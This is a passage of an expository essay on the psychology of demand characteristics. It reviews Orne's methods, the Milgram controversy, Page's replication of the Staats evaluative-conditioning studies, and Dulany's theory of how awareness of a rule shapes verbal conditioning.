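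Orne advised having someone other than the experimenter ask the subject open questions and refuse to accept "I don't know". Even then, it is uncertain when the subject worked out what was wanted. Orne pointed out that in verbal conditioning a subject may not realise what is going on until the last few minutes, or until the interviewer's questions prompt her. By then her knowledge can hardly have affected what she said. He proposed stopping different subjects at different points in the session and questioning them there. This requires more subjects, because the experimenter cannot use the same ones again.

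Another approach does not rely on the subject's memory. In what Orne called a "non-experiment", the experimenter shows people the room and the equipment, reads them the instructions and explains the treatment, but does not give it to them. He then asks them to fill in the tests as though they had received it. Since they have no behaviour to reason from, they must get their answers from the description. Daryl Bem used this method on studies of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. People who only heard the procedures described produced much the same data as the original subjects, even though the theory was known for surprising predictions.

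Orne's most elaborate method uses simulators. One experimenter tells people who cannot be hypnotised to pretend to be hypnotised, and sends them to a second experimenter, who does not know which subjects are pretending. Orne and Evans used simulators to test an older claim that hypnosis can make people do dangerous things. Five of six hypnotised subjects followed orders to pick up a snake they knew to be poisonous, take a penny out of fuming nitric acid with bare fingers, and throw acid at an assistant. All six simulators did the same, but none of Orne's faculty colleagues could be persuaded to try. Afterwards the subjects said they had never doubted that the experimenters had taken precautions.

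The simulators' behaviour shows that people can obey such orders without being hypnotised, but it does not show that the hypnotised subjects were pretending. Orne explained this with sodium amytal, a powerful sleeping drug. Someone who is told that three capsules would make him sleepy, but takes none, may do as badly on a concentration test as someone who took them, even though the drug does work. Orne called all these methods "quasi-controls" and insisted that they can never prove that demand characteristics produced a result. They can only show that subjects had enough information to produce it themselves.

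### The panic button

To show that the cues have an effect, an experimenter has to vary them and keep everything else the same. Orne and Karl Scheibe did this in a study published in 1964. Psychologists at the time were studying sensory deprivation, in which a person spends hours or days cut off from most sights and sounds, and they reported hallucinations and other disturbances in their subjects. Orne noticed that people seemed to break down about two-thirds of the way through, however long the experiment was. It took about ten days in two-week studies, about 16 hours in 24-hour studies, and about six hours in eight-hour studies.

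The investigators said that subjects did not know how long they would be isolated. But when Orne's team tried to arrange such a study, nobody could book an appointment without learning roughly how long it would take. For example, a student with an exam on Wednesday would ask, and an assistant would reassure him. In a non-experiment, people could then guess the usual symptoms from a description.

Orne and Scheibe put ten people through the usual procedures of a sensory deprivation experiment but left out the deprivation. These subjects had a medical screening, signed a release form and saw a tray of emergency drugs and syringes. The experimenter asked them to report anything strange they saw, heard or smelled, and showed them a red "panic button" that would bring immediate release. They then spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water, a sandwich and some optional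 sums. Ten control subjects spent four hours in the same conditions, but without the screening, the form or the button. The experimenter told them they were controls for a sensory deprivation experiment.

Everyone took the same ten tests before and after. On 13 of 14 measures, the panic-button group differed from the controls in the predicted direction, with changes like those that psychologists had attributed to sensory deprivation. Six of the differences were statistically significant at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard by which chance alone would produce one or two out of 14. A test combining all the measures gave stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme about once in a thousand times.

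This is good evidence that the trappings of an experiment can produce some of its results, but it is less clear how they did so. The controls knew they were controls and may have tried to seem normal, which could explain some of the difference. The emergency tray may also have frightened people, and frightened people can do badly on tests without wanting to please the experimenter. Orne and Scheibe thought social cues could probably determine what a subject actually experiences. Orne added that the study did not rule out real effects of sensory deprivation.

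### Milgram's objection

In 1968 Orne and Charles Holland applied these ideas to Stanley Milgram's famous obedience experiments at Yale University. Milgram had asked people to give another man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the first version that Milgram reported, 26 of 40 subjects continued to 450 volts. Orne and Holland argued that many of them must have realized the shocks were not real, because a sensible person who saw the experimenter sit calmly while a man demanded to be let out would conclude that nobody was being hurt.

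Holland repeated Milgram's experiment for his doctorate and questioned his subjects carefully afterwards. Three-quarters of those in the Milgram condition said they had not really believed in the shocks. He told another group beforehand that the shocks were only a tenth as strong as the labels indicated. This group obeyed about as often as the first and seemed just as anxious, and an experimenter who did not know what they had been told could not pick them out.

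Milgram answered angrily in 1972. Corneille and Lush quote him asking whether demand characteristics were a useful scientific notion, or a construction in which "conspiracy, distrust, contaminants, and concealed motives play a commanding part". Gibson (2019) summarises his more specific replies in *The Obedience Experiments*. Milgram said that his critics were speculating about what subjects thought, while his own questionnaires showed that only a minority had serious doubts. He argued that people who had obeyed might later claim to have known it was a sham, because the alternative was to admit that they had been willing to torture someone. He also argued that if they had gone on because they trusted the experimenter, this was the power of authority he was studying.

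It was unfair to call Holland's interviews speculation, though his subjects had the same motive to excuse themselves. Trust does not settle the matter in Milgram's favour either. Arthur Miller, a psychologist who wrote a history of the controversy, pointed out that on Orne and Holland's account people obeyed because they knew that nobody was being hurt, which is different from hurting someone because an authority demands it. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz later analysed interviews that Milgram's team had held straight after the sessions, and found that most participants doubted the harm was real. This supports Orne and Holland, although the participants may already have been making excuses.

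Milgram's broader complaint does identify a weakness, because a critic could use Orne's account to explain any result after the event. If subjects do what the hypothesis predicts, Orne can say that they were being helpful. If they do the opposite, he can say that the cues were too obvious or that the subjects guessed wrong. If they deny having guessed anything, he can point to the pact of ignorance or to cues that they perceived only dimly.

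### What would count against the idea

Orne held that every experiment has demand characteristics and that they always have some effect. It is hard to imagine a result that would refute this. But he also held that they matter a great deal in some experiments and hardly at all in others, and a claim about how much they matter in a particular experiment can be refuted.

Orne and Evans showed how subjects can work out what is wanted in a study in which the hypnotist disappeared. While a hypnotised subject was tapping his foot to imaginary music, the equipment stopped, apparently because of a power failure, and the experimenter rushed out. If hypnotised people are only performing for the experimenter, they should stop once he has gone. Five of the six hypnotised subjects took some time to come round, but five of the six simulators, who were only pretending to be hypnotised, kept pretending for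 the whole half hour. The simulators had realised that the power failure was staged and that someone was still watching. Orne therefore refused to draw any conclusion from the hypnotised group.

Orne and Evans then hid the means of observation and made sure every light and machine went off. This time five of six simulators stopped pretending as soon as the experimenter left, while the hypnotised subjects again took a long time to rouse themselves. Orne accepted this as evidence that the hypnotised subjects were doing more than playing a part for the experimenter. The groups were tiny, but the study could have produced the opposite result, which answers part of Milgram's complaint.

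An equivalent test for verbal conditioning would change what subjects believe the experimenter wants while approval continues to follow the same words. If subjects still said those words more often, demand characteristics could not explain the increase. Rosenfeld and Baer's double-agent experiment comes close to this test, because the interviewer's prompts changed even though he thought the researchers wanted something else from him.

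Verplanck's conversations also count against Orne's original account, if the students' tallies are reliable. But Orne's definition became broader. Corneille and Lush quote a version from 2000 that covers the cues and "mutual role expectations" in any social context, including psychotherapy. That would include a conversation between roommates. As the definition broadens, it becomes harder to find a conversation that could count against it, and Milgram's complaint becomes more justified.

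The original version makes a more definite prediction about ordinary verbal conditioning. Some subjects may know which words earn a "good" without thinking that the experimenter wants to hear more of them. If Orne is right, knowing this rule should affect what subjects say much less than knowing what the experimenter wants. Page set out to measure the two kinds of knowledge separately.

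## Conditioning described again as cooperation

Most reports of verbal conditioning gave group averages, which can hide what individual subjects did. Page and Lumia (1968), in *Cooperation with demand characteristics and the bimodal distribution of verbal conditioning data*, examined individual scores in a pronoun task like Taffel's and found two clusters. All the students in the upper cluster said afterwards that they had known during the session what the experimenter wanted and had cooperated.

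An invented example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose that ten students each make up 20 sentences and normally begin eight of them with "I" or "we". The experimenter starts saying "good" after those sentences. Eight students carry on as before, while the other two begin all 20 sentences with the approved pronouns. The group average rises from 8 to 10.4, an increase of 30 per cent. Anyone who saw only the average might conclude that approval had slightly influenced everyone, when it had changed the speech of only two students.

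Two clusters fit poorly with the idea that each "good" slightly strengthens a habit, because most people would then shift to some extent. But they do not show that people in the upper cluster were trying to please anyone, since a student who had worked out the rule and enjoyed being right would also follow it nearly every time. Wilson and Verplanck's experiment does not fit the pattern. When they approved of plural nouns, 13 of their 14 subjects said more of them, so the rise did not come from a small minority.

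Page and Lumia also asked the cooperative students when they had caught on. Their answers closely matched the point at which they had begun to favour the approved pronouns, which counts against the idea that people notice a change in their speech only once it is well under way. But the students answered after the session, and a student who remembers when her sentences changed may assume that she understood the task at that moment. Page and Lumia had expected students tested late in the semester, who knew more psychology, to condition more strongly, but the difference was not significant.

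Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues (1966), in *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research*, had 19 male experimenters run a Taffel-type task with 60 women. They led half of the men to expect conditioning and half to expect none. Within each half, they made conditioning seem desirable to some of the men and undesirable to the others. The men who both wanted and expected conditioning obtained it, but so did those who neither wanted nor expected it. This result is compatible with Page's account, in which subjects supply what the experimenter wants, because a woman who hears "good" after each "I" sentence will probably conclude that he wants more of them, whatever he privately hopes.

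Page published another verbal conditioning experiment on the role of demand characteristics in 1972. His most detailed evidence, though, comes from a different kind of conditioning, in which the experimenter gives no approval.

### Pleasant and unpleasant syllables

In classical conditioning, a neutral event regularly comes just before one that already produces a reaction, until the neutral event produces a similar reaction by itself. In the standard example, Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal that had come before food. Staats and Staats (1957), in *Meaning Established by Classical Conditioning*, reasoned that a word's meaning is also a kind of reaction, so conditioning should be able to attach that meaning to a meaningless syllable.

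The experimenters told students at Arizona State College that the study was about how people learn two kinds of material at once. Six nonsense syllables appeared on a screen in random order, 18 times each. About a second after each syllable appeared, the experimenter spoke a word and the students repeated it aloud. For one group, YOF always came with pleasant words such as "beauty", "gift" and "happy", and XEH with unpleasant ones such as "thief", "bitter" and "ugly". For a second group, the pairings were reversed. The other four syllables came with neutral words such as "chair" and "pencil". The experimenter used a new word each time so that students would not simply link YOF with "beauty".

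The students then rated each syllable from 1 (pleasant) to 7 (unpleasant). The syllable paired with pleasant words averaged about 2.8, and the one paired with unpleasant words about 4.8. Two more experiments produced similar effects with words that suggested activity or strength. When Staats and Staats asked the students to write down their thoughts about the experiment, nine of the 86 showed that they had noticed a connection between certain words and syllables. Staats and Staats left these nine out of the analysis and concluded that people can learn meaning without awareness. The following year, they published a version that used real names instead of syllables. As Jones, Olson and Fazio (2010) describe it, students rated a nationality as more pleasant if its name had been paired with pleasant words.

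This procedure suited Page because it makes the two kinds of knowledge easier to separate. A student who realises that "I" earns a "good" can hardly avoid thinking that the experimenter likes to hear it. But a student may notice that YOF comes with pleasant words in a list without having any idea what the experimenter hopes to find.

Page thought many students worked this out. A student who notices the pattern realises that the experimenter has not explained everything, and begins to look for a hidden purpose. When he hands her a scale from pleasant to unpleasant, she sees what it is for and can either mark YOF as pleasant, as he seems to expect, or refuse to go along. Page had interviewed subjects in an earlier study for his master's thesis, which used names including "Bill". One woman told him she did not dislike the name, which was her husband's, but "for purposes of this experiment, I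 marked Bill bad".

### Page's version of the experiment

Page repeated the procedure with 288 introductory psychology students at the University of Nebraska, in 12 groups of 24. He used YOF and WUH as the critical syllables, and swapped the pleasant and unpleasant words paired with them for half the groups. He also changed two other conditions.

The first factor was the time of the semester. Half of the students took part in the first two weeks and the rest 11 weeks later. If the effect depended on working out what a psychologist expects, a semester of psychology should increase it. Page divided the class lists at random rather than letting students volunteer, because people who sign up early may differ from people who sign up late. He also swore the early students to secrecy.

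The second was how hard the pattern was to spot. Besides YOF and WUH, some groups saw two syllables, some four, and some ten. Every group received the same 18 pairings for each critical syllable. Page argued that if the pairings worked automatically, the extra syllables should make no difference.

After the students had rated the syllables, Page gave them a surprise test, with five minutes to write down the spoken words that went with each syllable. Nobody had told them to learn these connections. A student who had noticed that YOF went with pleasant words could give many correct answers, while one who had not could only guess. Page could therefore estimate contingency awareness without asking about it directly.

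Each student then answered a questionnaire of 17 questions, each on its own sheet. It first asked about the purpose of the experiment, then whether she had noticed any connection, when she had noticed it, and how she had chosen her ratings. It also asked whether she had thought the experimenter expected particular ratings, and whether she had thought so before or during the rating or only afterwards.

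Two judges read the answers and counted a student as contingency aware only if she correctly identified at least one critical pairing, was reasonably certain of it, and reported having known it during the experiment. To count as demand aware as well, she had to have known before rating the syllables how the experimenter expected her to rate them. The judges disagreed about contingency awareness for five students and about demand awareness for 20.

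### Who produced the effect

Page gave each student one score, the difference between the ratings of the two syllables. Scores could run from −6 to +6, and a positive score meant that the student preferred the syllable paired with pleasant words. The average for all 288 students was 1.37, which reproduced the Staats effect. Page then divided the students by what they said they had known, and fewer than a third of them accounted for the effect.

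| What students reported knowing before the ratings | Number of students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the pairings nor what was expected | 177 | −0.02 |
| The pairings only | 18 | 0.11 |
| Both, and cooperated | 86 | 4.6 |
| Both, and resisted | 7 | No effect |

The 86 cooperative students account for the whole average, since their total score divided by all 288 students is 1.37. More than half of these 86 scored the maximum of 6, compared with two of the students who did not know what was expected. Most of the cooperative students who scored below 6 had noticed only one of the two pairings. They gave the syllable in that pairing an extreme rating and rated the other as they would any nonsense syllable.

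The students who did not know what was expected rated YOF and WUH much as people rated syllables that had been paired with neutral words. This conflicts with Staats and Staats's claim that the effect occurred in people who were unaware. Eighteen pairings may have been too few to affect those students, but Staats and Staats had used the same number.

Both of Page's predictions about the altered conditions held. Students tested late in the semester averaged 1.80, against 0.94 for those tested early. The averages were 1.77 with two extra syllables, 1.68 with four and 0.66 with ten. These comparisons do not depend on what students said they had noticed, because Page decided when each student took part and how many syllables they saw. The early students were less naive than he had hoped, since almost half of them already knew what conditioning was. The semester effect also did not appear in Page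 and Lumia's pronoun task, perhaps because students can see through that task without a psychology course.

To compare the two kinds of awareness, Page used phi, a correlation between two yes-or-no measures in which 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. He counted a student as conditioned if she scored at least 4. Conditioning had a phi of 0.67 with contingency awareness, 0.69 with the surprise test, and 0.81 with demand awareness. Page concluded that knowing what the experimenter expected explained the ratings better than knowing the pairings did.

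The gap between the two correlations depends on the 18 students who knew the pairings but not what was expected. Their average of 0.11 is what Orne's theory predicts, since they did not know what would help the experimenter. But the group is small, and its members were classified by their answers to the questionnaire. A student who has just rated YOF neutral may find it natural to answer that she did not think anyone expected her to call it pleasant.

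It is also hard to call the other 86 students cooperative because of the questions Page used to decide this. One asked students to suppose that they had known what was expected, and to rate their attitude on a scale from "Resist the influence" to "Mark the right answers". A student who had come to find YOF rather pleasant, and rated it accordingly, had no obvious place on that scale. Another question asked whether knowing the pairings had affected the ratings, but ratings affected in this way could still be sincere. The pattern of scores shows that these students did what the experimenter expected, but not that all of them privately disagreed with their ratings, as the woman who marked down her husband's name did.

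Page later used the same approach on another well-known finding, Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage's report that angry people behaved more aggressively when there was a weapon in the room. According to Corneille and Lush, Page and Scheidt mostly failed to reproduce this effect in 1971, but did find it in subjects who knew the hypothesis and seemed willing to go along with it. Page and Scheidt remarked that experiments with the most blatant cues "may be the most effective in obtaining publishable results".

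### The replies from Insko and Staats

Chester Insko, who ran the Aloha Week survey, had already studied the Staats effect with William Oakes in 1966. They too measured both kinds of awareness, but found that demand awareness explained nothing beyond what contingency awareness explained. In their view, students consciously form a concept of which syllable goes with pleasant words and use it to rate the syllables. A student could then call YOF pleasant because she has learned that it goes with pleasant words, without wanting to please anyone.

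Page thought the difference came from how Insko and Oakes had measured awareness. They asked fewer questions than he did, asked them aloud, and graded each student's demand awareness by how clearly she expressed it. Page assumed that a student either knew what was expected or did not, and that a grade for clarity partly measured how well she talked. He also pointed out that Insko and Oakes had not asked when the students noticed the pairings. But Page's own rules counted a student as demand aware only if she was also contingency aware, so his two measures were bound to overlap. He accepted that further research would have to settle the disagreement.

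Arthur Staats answered Page in the same journal in 1969. *Attitude Change by Tachistoscopic Pairings of Complex Pictorial Stimuli* (Penner, 1976) reviews the exchange. Staats explained the two clusters differently, arguing that the students who showed no effect had been distracted and so could not have been conditioned. Distraction would also explain why ten extra syllables weakened the effect. It does not as easily explain the 18 students who paid enough attention to notice the pairings and still showed no effect, or the seven who resisted.

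Staats also objected to the questionnaire. *Positive and Negative Attitudinal Affect Established by Classical Conditioning* (Zanna, Kiesler and Pilkonis, 1970) quotes him as writing that such questionnaires may "produce varying levels of 'awareness' as well as measure it". A student who has rated YOF as pleasant, and then reads a question about whether the experimenter expected certain ratings, can easily infer that expectation from the question and believe she had noticed it all along.

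Page replied in 1974 that conditioning theorists "really cannot have it both ways". They could not design experiments full of obvious cues, claim that students missed them, and then say that the same students became highly sensitive to cues as soon as they picked up a questionnaire. This complaint is fair, but it does not refute the objection, because Page's questions spelled out the idea that the experimenter expected something, and a slide of YOF does not.

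Page also ran a further experiment, which Penner summarises, in which he asked about awareness while the pairings were still going on. All the students he classed as demand aware said they had caught on during the pairings, before he asked. A year later Weber and Riddell varied the length and question order of Page's questionnaire, and neither change affected how many students reported demand awareness. So Page's long series of increasingly specific questions did not create the awareness by itself, although a single leading question might still create it.

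Penner's own experiments give Staats some support. He flashed pictures at 40 men for a tenth of a second each. He always followed one neutral landscape with pleasant pictures, and another with neutral or, in the second experiment, partly gruesome ones. The men's ratings of the landscapes did not change significantly. Yet men could describe the purpose of the experiment and its pairings without being able to pick out the pictures involved. They may have worked out a plausible purpose from the questions or the set-up, without noticing the pairings as they happened.

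### Sorting people by what they report

Page chose the number of syllables and the time of the semester, but not who became aware. He sorted students by what they said afterwards and compared the groups' ratings. The students who noticed the pairings may also have been more attentive, more interested or better at remembering words, any of which might have made them more responsive to the pairings.

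A better test is to tell some people what is wanted and keep it from others. When Richman and colleagues did this in Cincinnati, the students who had heard in the corridor about the pronouns used more of them from the start, so knowing what is wanted can produce the behaviour.

In a 1969 experiment, Henri Begleiter and colleagues paired geometric figures with pleasant and unpleasant words and varied how much they told people about the pairings. According to Penner, they told one group exactly which figures went with which kind of word, told a second only that there were pairings related to the experiment's purpose, and told a third nothing. The uninformed group showed the largest effect, the partly informed group a smaller one, and the fully informed group none. If people change their ratings because they know the pairings and guess the purpose, the order should have been the opposite. Orne's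 idea that people resist cues that are too obvious might explain the result, but then Page would need to explain why his own demand-aware students so rarely resisted.

Zanna and colleagues instead told people all about the pairings but concealed the experiment's purpose. Fifty women at Yale University, three of whom they later excluded, believed that the experimenter was looking for a better bodily measure than heart rate. He gave them all a series of electric shocks and explained that one word would announce the shocks and another would signal their end. For some women, "light" announced the shocks and "dark" signaled their end, and for others the words were reversed. A control group heard "begin" and "end" instead.

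The experimenter then offered each woman a rest and brought in a second man, who supposedly wanted help with a study of his own. He did not know which word had announced the shocks. He asked her to rate 20 words and phrases, including "light" and "dark". She had no apparent reason to think her ratings concerned the first experimenter. When questioned later, all the women said they had believed both cover stories.

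In the control group, "light" scored 4.2 points higher than "dark" on a scale from 5 to 35. The gap was 4.9 points for women when "dark" had signaled the shocks and 1.3 points when "light" had. The differences were in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance. Zanna and colleagues then looked only at women who had shown reliable skin responses in the interval when a shock might come. For these women, the gap was 7.6 points when "dark" had signaled the shocks and slightly below zero when "light" had, and this result was statistically significant. It also carried over to "white" and "black", which had not been part of the procedure.

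The women knew the pairings, so this result is not evidence of learning without contingency awareness. It does suggest that people can change their ratings without knowing what anyone expects, which Page's 18 students did not do, although a shock is much more unpleasant than the word "ugly". But the result was significant only after Zanna and colleagues had selected women by how their skin responded, and these women may have differed from the rest in other ways. The objection to Page's sorting therefore applies here too. Brender, in *The Classical Conditioning of Positive and Negative Attitude Change*, found a similar dislike of photographs of faces shown before a shock. The dislike had faded only slightly after 30 days, and Brender concluded from a control experiment that demand characteristics had little to do with it.

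Later research confirms that awareness of the pairings matters, but does not show that politeness is the reason. Schmidt and De Houwer (2012) cite a 2010 analysis that combined many studies of evaluative conditioning, the current name for changes in liking of the kind that Staats and Staats reported. Awareness of the pairings accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in the effect. In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, one visual signal came before a puff of air to the eye. Many people did not notice the connection and did not learn to blink at that signal in particular. Telling people about it greatly increased both awareness and blinking. People brace for a puff of air for their own sake, so knowledge can be necessary for learning even when there is little reason to oblige the experimenter. Page's unaware students may likewise have shown no effect because they had not learned the pairings,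 but that would not explain why the aware students gave the ratings they did.

Learning without awareness does seem to exist in a narrow form. In *Unconscious Conditioning*, Greenwald and De Houwer showed people strings of consonants, too briefly for most of them to see, followed by familiar words from one of two categories. The strings still helped people sort the words quickly and accurately. But when the strings were clearly visible, as the syllables were in Staats and Staats's work, people learned nothing from them unless they were aware of the connection.

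### Names in a classroom and signals at sea

Page's results make it very hard to accept the original claim that the Staats procedure changed the attitudes of students who had not noticed anything. They also explain how a laboratory could produce the effect repeatedly, because each new class would contain a similar share of students who worked out what the experimenter wanted and went along with it. Page called the effect "entirely" a product of demand characteristics. That goes further than his data, since students who learned the pairings and sincerely changed their view of YOF would have produced the same scores.

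He accepted that people outside the laboratory learn their attitudes, "perhaps sometimes through a process similar to classical conditioning", and objected only to the belief that a short, artificial experiment could demonstrate this. He suspected that psychologists at the time could not test the idea in a laboratory at all.

Some studies looked for effects beyond the rating scale. Penner describes one from 1968 in which Early used the Staats procedure to pair the names of certain fourth- and fifth-grade children with pleasant words. During free play afterwards, classmates approached these children more often than children whose names had not been part of the procedure. Berkowitz and Knurek similarly paired a name with unpleasant words, and their adult subjects later behaved less warmly towards a person who supposedly had that name. A subject who only wanted to give the right answer on a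 questionnaire had no need to treat anyone differently afterwards. He might still have done so if he saw the connection between the two parts of the study, and Penner does not report how closely the researchers checked for this in either study.

Evidence from outside psychology laboratories is scarcer. In 1962 Edwards and Acker tested US Navy veterans of the Second World War, for whom a "battle stations" signal had regularly come before fighting. Their skin still responded to the signal 15 to 20 years later. The men had known what the signal meant, but they had learned to fear it in war, not to please an experimenter. Their reaction was to danger, though, so it is weak evidence on whether a murmur of approval can shape someone's opinions.

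People can know what someone is trying to get them to do and still be influenced. Penner gives the example of television commercials that repeatedly show a product alongside beautiful scenery. Viewers know that the advertiser wants them to like the product, and some may come to like it anyway. By Page's criteria, these viewers would count as demand aware, even though their liking would be sincere.

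## Learning the rule first and then deciding whether to follow it

Orne and Page asked what a subject thinks the experimenter wants, while Don Dulany and Charles Spielberger started with what she thinks will happen if she says a particular word. On their account, a student who hears "good" after some of her sentences wonders why and tests her guesses. If one works, she has consciously learned what prompts the praise and can then use that knowledge or ignore it. She may use it because she enjoys the praise, likes being right or wants to help.

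### A wrong rule that worked

Dulany repeated Greenspoon's plural-noun experiment and published the results in 1961. According to Dixon, none of Dulany's students could say afterwards that plural nouns had earned approval. By the usual definition they were all unaware, so any rise in plural nouns would have counted as conditioning without awareness.

Dulany looked at what the students had thought instead. Thirty-four believed the experimenter was studying how they associated words, and 11 of them also believed he approved when they stayed in the same category. Those 11 showed a large rise in plural nouns. Students who thought only that he was studying associations showed a moderate rise, and those with no hypothesis did not differ significantly from the control group.

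When an experimenter is approving plural nouns, a speaker who follows the wrong rule, "stay in one category", can still get a lot of approval. Bulgarella (1965), in *The Role of Awareness in Verbal Learning*, gives the example of a student who says "diamonds", "rubies" and "pearls". If she hears "mmm-hmm" after "diamonds", she may take it as a hint to continue with jewels. Her next words will probably be plural too, because people tend to keep to one grammatical form when they list things. If she says "ocean" and hears nothing, she tries another topic. She will therefore spend more time on plural lists without thinking about grammar. Dulany called a rule of this kind a correlated hypothesis.

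Greenspoon excluded only students who could state the real connection. A student who thought he was approving mentions of jewels would have stayed in his analysis and been counted as unaware, even though she was deliberately following a rule.

Greenspoon replied in 1963 that one word can cue the next, so that "diamonds" prompts "rubies" without any rule. Dixon adds that an interviewer's questions may lead students to look back over what they said. Those who had produced lists would then report a rule about lists, although the rule had not guided them. Dulany's figures are compatible with this reply, because they show only that the students who reported the rule said more plural nouns.

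### Reward and compliance in one formula

Dulany later developed a theory of "propositional control". He held that people decide how to act based on beliefs they could put into sentences, so an experimenter can predict what they will do by asking them. McPhee (1975), in *A Reconceptualized Model of Message-Attitude-Behavior Relationships*, sets out the 1968 version of the theory, which has six quantities.

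| Symbol | Dulany's name for it | What the subject would say |
|---|---|---|
| RHd | Hypothesis of the distribution of reinforcement | "This kind of response brings the 'good'" |
| RHs | Hypothesis of the significance of a reinforcer | "The 'good' means I have just done what I was supposed to do" |
| RSv | Subjective value of a reinforcer | "The 'good' felt pleasant" |
| BH | Behavioural hypothesis | "This kind of response is what I am supposed to do" |
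| MC | Motivation to comply | "I want to do whatever I am supposed to do" |
| BI | Behavioural intention | "This kind of response is what I am trying to do" |

Two equations connect them:

BH = w₀ (RHd × RHs)

BI = w₁ (RHd × RSv) + w₂ (BH × MC)

The researcher estimates the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ from the data. According to the second equation, a subject's intention depends on the reward she expects multiplied by how much she likes it (RHd × RSv), and on what she thinks she is supposed to do multiplied by how much she wants to do it (BH × MC). *Predicting Behavioral Intentions* (1976) describes this second product as the perceived "demands" of the situation together with the motive to meet them, so Orne's good subject fits the formula as someone with a high MC.

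Reward and compliance are hard to tell apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each belief or wish runs from −1 to +1, and every weight is 1. Ann and Beth are both certain that sentences with "I" bring a "good" (RHd = 1) and that "good" means they are doing what they should (RHs = 1), so BH is 1 for both. Ann enjoys hearing "good" (RSv = 0.8) but does not care what she is supposed to do (MC = 0). Beth is indifferent to the word (RSv = 0) but wants to do what she is supposed to do (MC = 0.8). Ann's intention is (1 × 0.8) + (1 × 0) = 0.8. Beth's is (1 × 0) + (1 × 0.8) = 0.8, so an experimenter who counts their sentences will see no difference between them.

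| Change to the session | Ann's intention | Beth's intention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The experimenter stops saying "good" and both notice (RHd = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| "Good" becomes tiresome and gives no pleasure (RSv = 0) | 0 | 0.8 |
| "Good" no longer indicates what they are supposed to do (RHs = 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| "Good" comes to mean that they are doing the wrong thing (RHs = −1) | 0.8 | −0.8 |

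Most experimenters made only the change in the second row, stopping the approval and watching the response decline. This cannot distinguish Ann from Beth, because RHd contributes to both halves of the formula. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to keep saying "good" and change either how pleasant it is or what it means. If he convinces both women that "good" follows the sentences they are supposed to avoid, Ann will keep using "I" and Beth will start avoiding it.

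Praise is an awkward reward for this test because people enjoy "good" largely for what it means. Ann might stop liking the word once she learned that it marked her mistakes. Bulgarella describes a 1962 experiment that avoided this problem by using a reward that is pleasant in itself. Paul, Eriksen and Humphreys had people sit in a chamber heated to 105°F (about 41°C), misled them about the study's purpose and gave them a sham task. Whenever a subject made a particular movement, for example of the face or mouth, the researchers delivered a puff of cool air. Almost everyone said they wanted the air very much, but only those who had noticed the connection made the movement more often.

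Those who noticed had an obvious reason of their own to move, so there is little need to suppose that they were trying to please the experimenter. The air did not change the behaviour of people who wanted it just as much but had not worked out how to get it. Dulany's theory predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewards strengthen behaviour automatically.

The formula also fit the results of Dulany's own experiments well. In 1962 he found that subjects' performance correlated 0.36 with knowing what brought the approval, 0.57 with knowing what they were supposed to do, and 0.71 with what they said they were trying to do. Similarly, the ratings of Page's students were more closely related to knowing what he expected than to knowing the pairings. In the 1968 study, the components of the formula accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in subjects' intentions.

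These figures are less impressive than they look, because the 77 per cent refers to intentions that subjects reported, and Dulany predicted these from other things the same subjects reported. A student who says she was trying to use "I" will probably also say she knew she was supposed to, if only to be consistent. *Predicting Behavioral Intentions* raises a further doubt about whether BH and MC are separate, because people may not see an expectation as applying to them unless they already feel they should meet it. In that study's surveys about learning statistics and nuclear power, a measure of the motive to comply did not improve the prediction. If the same is true in the laboratory, a questionnaire will not show whether Beth only knew what the experimenter wanted or also wished to provide it.

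Dixon and William Oakes tested the theory in 1965 by trying to stop subjects from thinking. In a sentence task like Taffel's, they filled the ten-second pause between cards with a complicated colour-naming exercise. These subjects conditioned as well as a group with free pauses. Subjects who knew the contingency conditioned more in the free-pause group, but in the colour-naming group conditioning was unrelated to this knowledge or to anything else in Dulany's scheme that Dixon and Oakes measured. This is some of the better evidence against Dulany, because the amount of learning stayed the same while its connection with awareness disappeared. However, the colour-naming may have affected subjects' memory more than their thinking, so that they had ideas during the task but could not recall them in the interview.

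### Whether people notice before they change

In Dulany's account, people work out a rule and then change what they say. Behaviourists such as Verplanck thought the change could come first and that people might notice it later, if at all.

Psychologists once hoped to tell from the shape of the learning curve whether people were aware of the rule they were learning. In 1934, Edward Thorndike and a colleague, Rock, read out words and asked people to say whatever came to mind. They said "right" if the answer was a word likely to follow in a sentence and "wrong" if it was connected in meaning. Correct answers rose gradually, and Thorndike and Rock took this as evidence of learning without awareness, since someone who sees the rule ought to improve suddenly. Irwin and colleagues then repeated the experiment but told some people the rule. Those people also improved gradually, so gradual improvement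 does not show that someone is unaware of the rule.

In 1952, Postman and Jarrett used the same task and asked people to state the rule after every 20 words. Those who eventually stated it had already improved significantly before they could do so, which seems to support the behaviourists. But people who never stated it did not improve significantly. Dulany's jewels suggest an explanation for the early improvement, that people may follow a partly correct hunch for a while before they can state the rule.

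A later study by Philbrick and Postman is harder for Dulany to explain. People answered each word with a number, and the correct number was one less than the number of letters in the word. Those who could not state this rule still learned a significant amount, although less than those who could. But a correlated hypothesis might have helped them, because anyone who guessed that longer words needed bigger numbers would have got more answers right.

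DeNike (1964) made the best-known attempt to establish the order. Like Greenspoon, he had subjects say words, but he stopped them after every 25 to write down their thoughts about the experiment. He later used these notes and a detailed interview to determine when each subject had become aware. Bulgarella reports that awareness and the rise in approved words appeared in the same block of 25.

If approval had influenced subjects long before they noticed the rule, their use of the approved words should have begun to rise in an earlier block. DeNike's result therefore rules out a long delay but not a short one. The method would give the same result whether a subject began to favour the approved words and noticed the rule later in the same block, or noticed the rule first. Asking subjects to write down their thoughts may also have encouraged them to look for a rule they would otherwise have missed.

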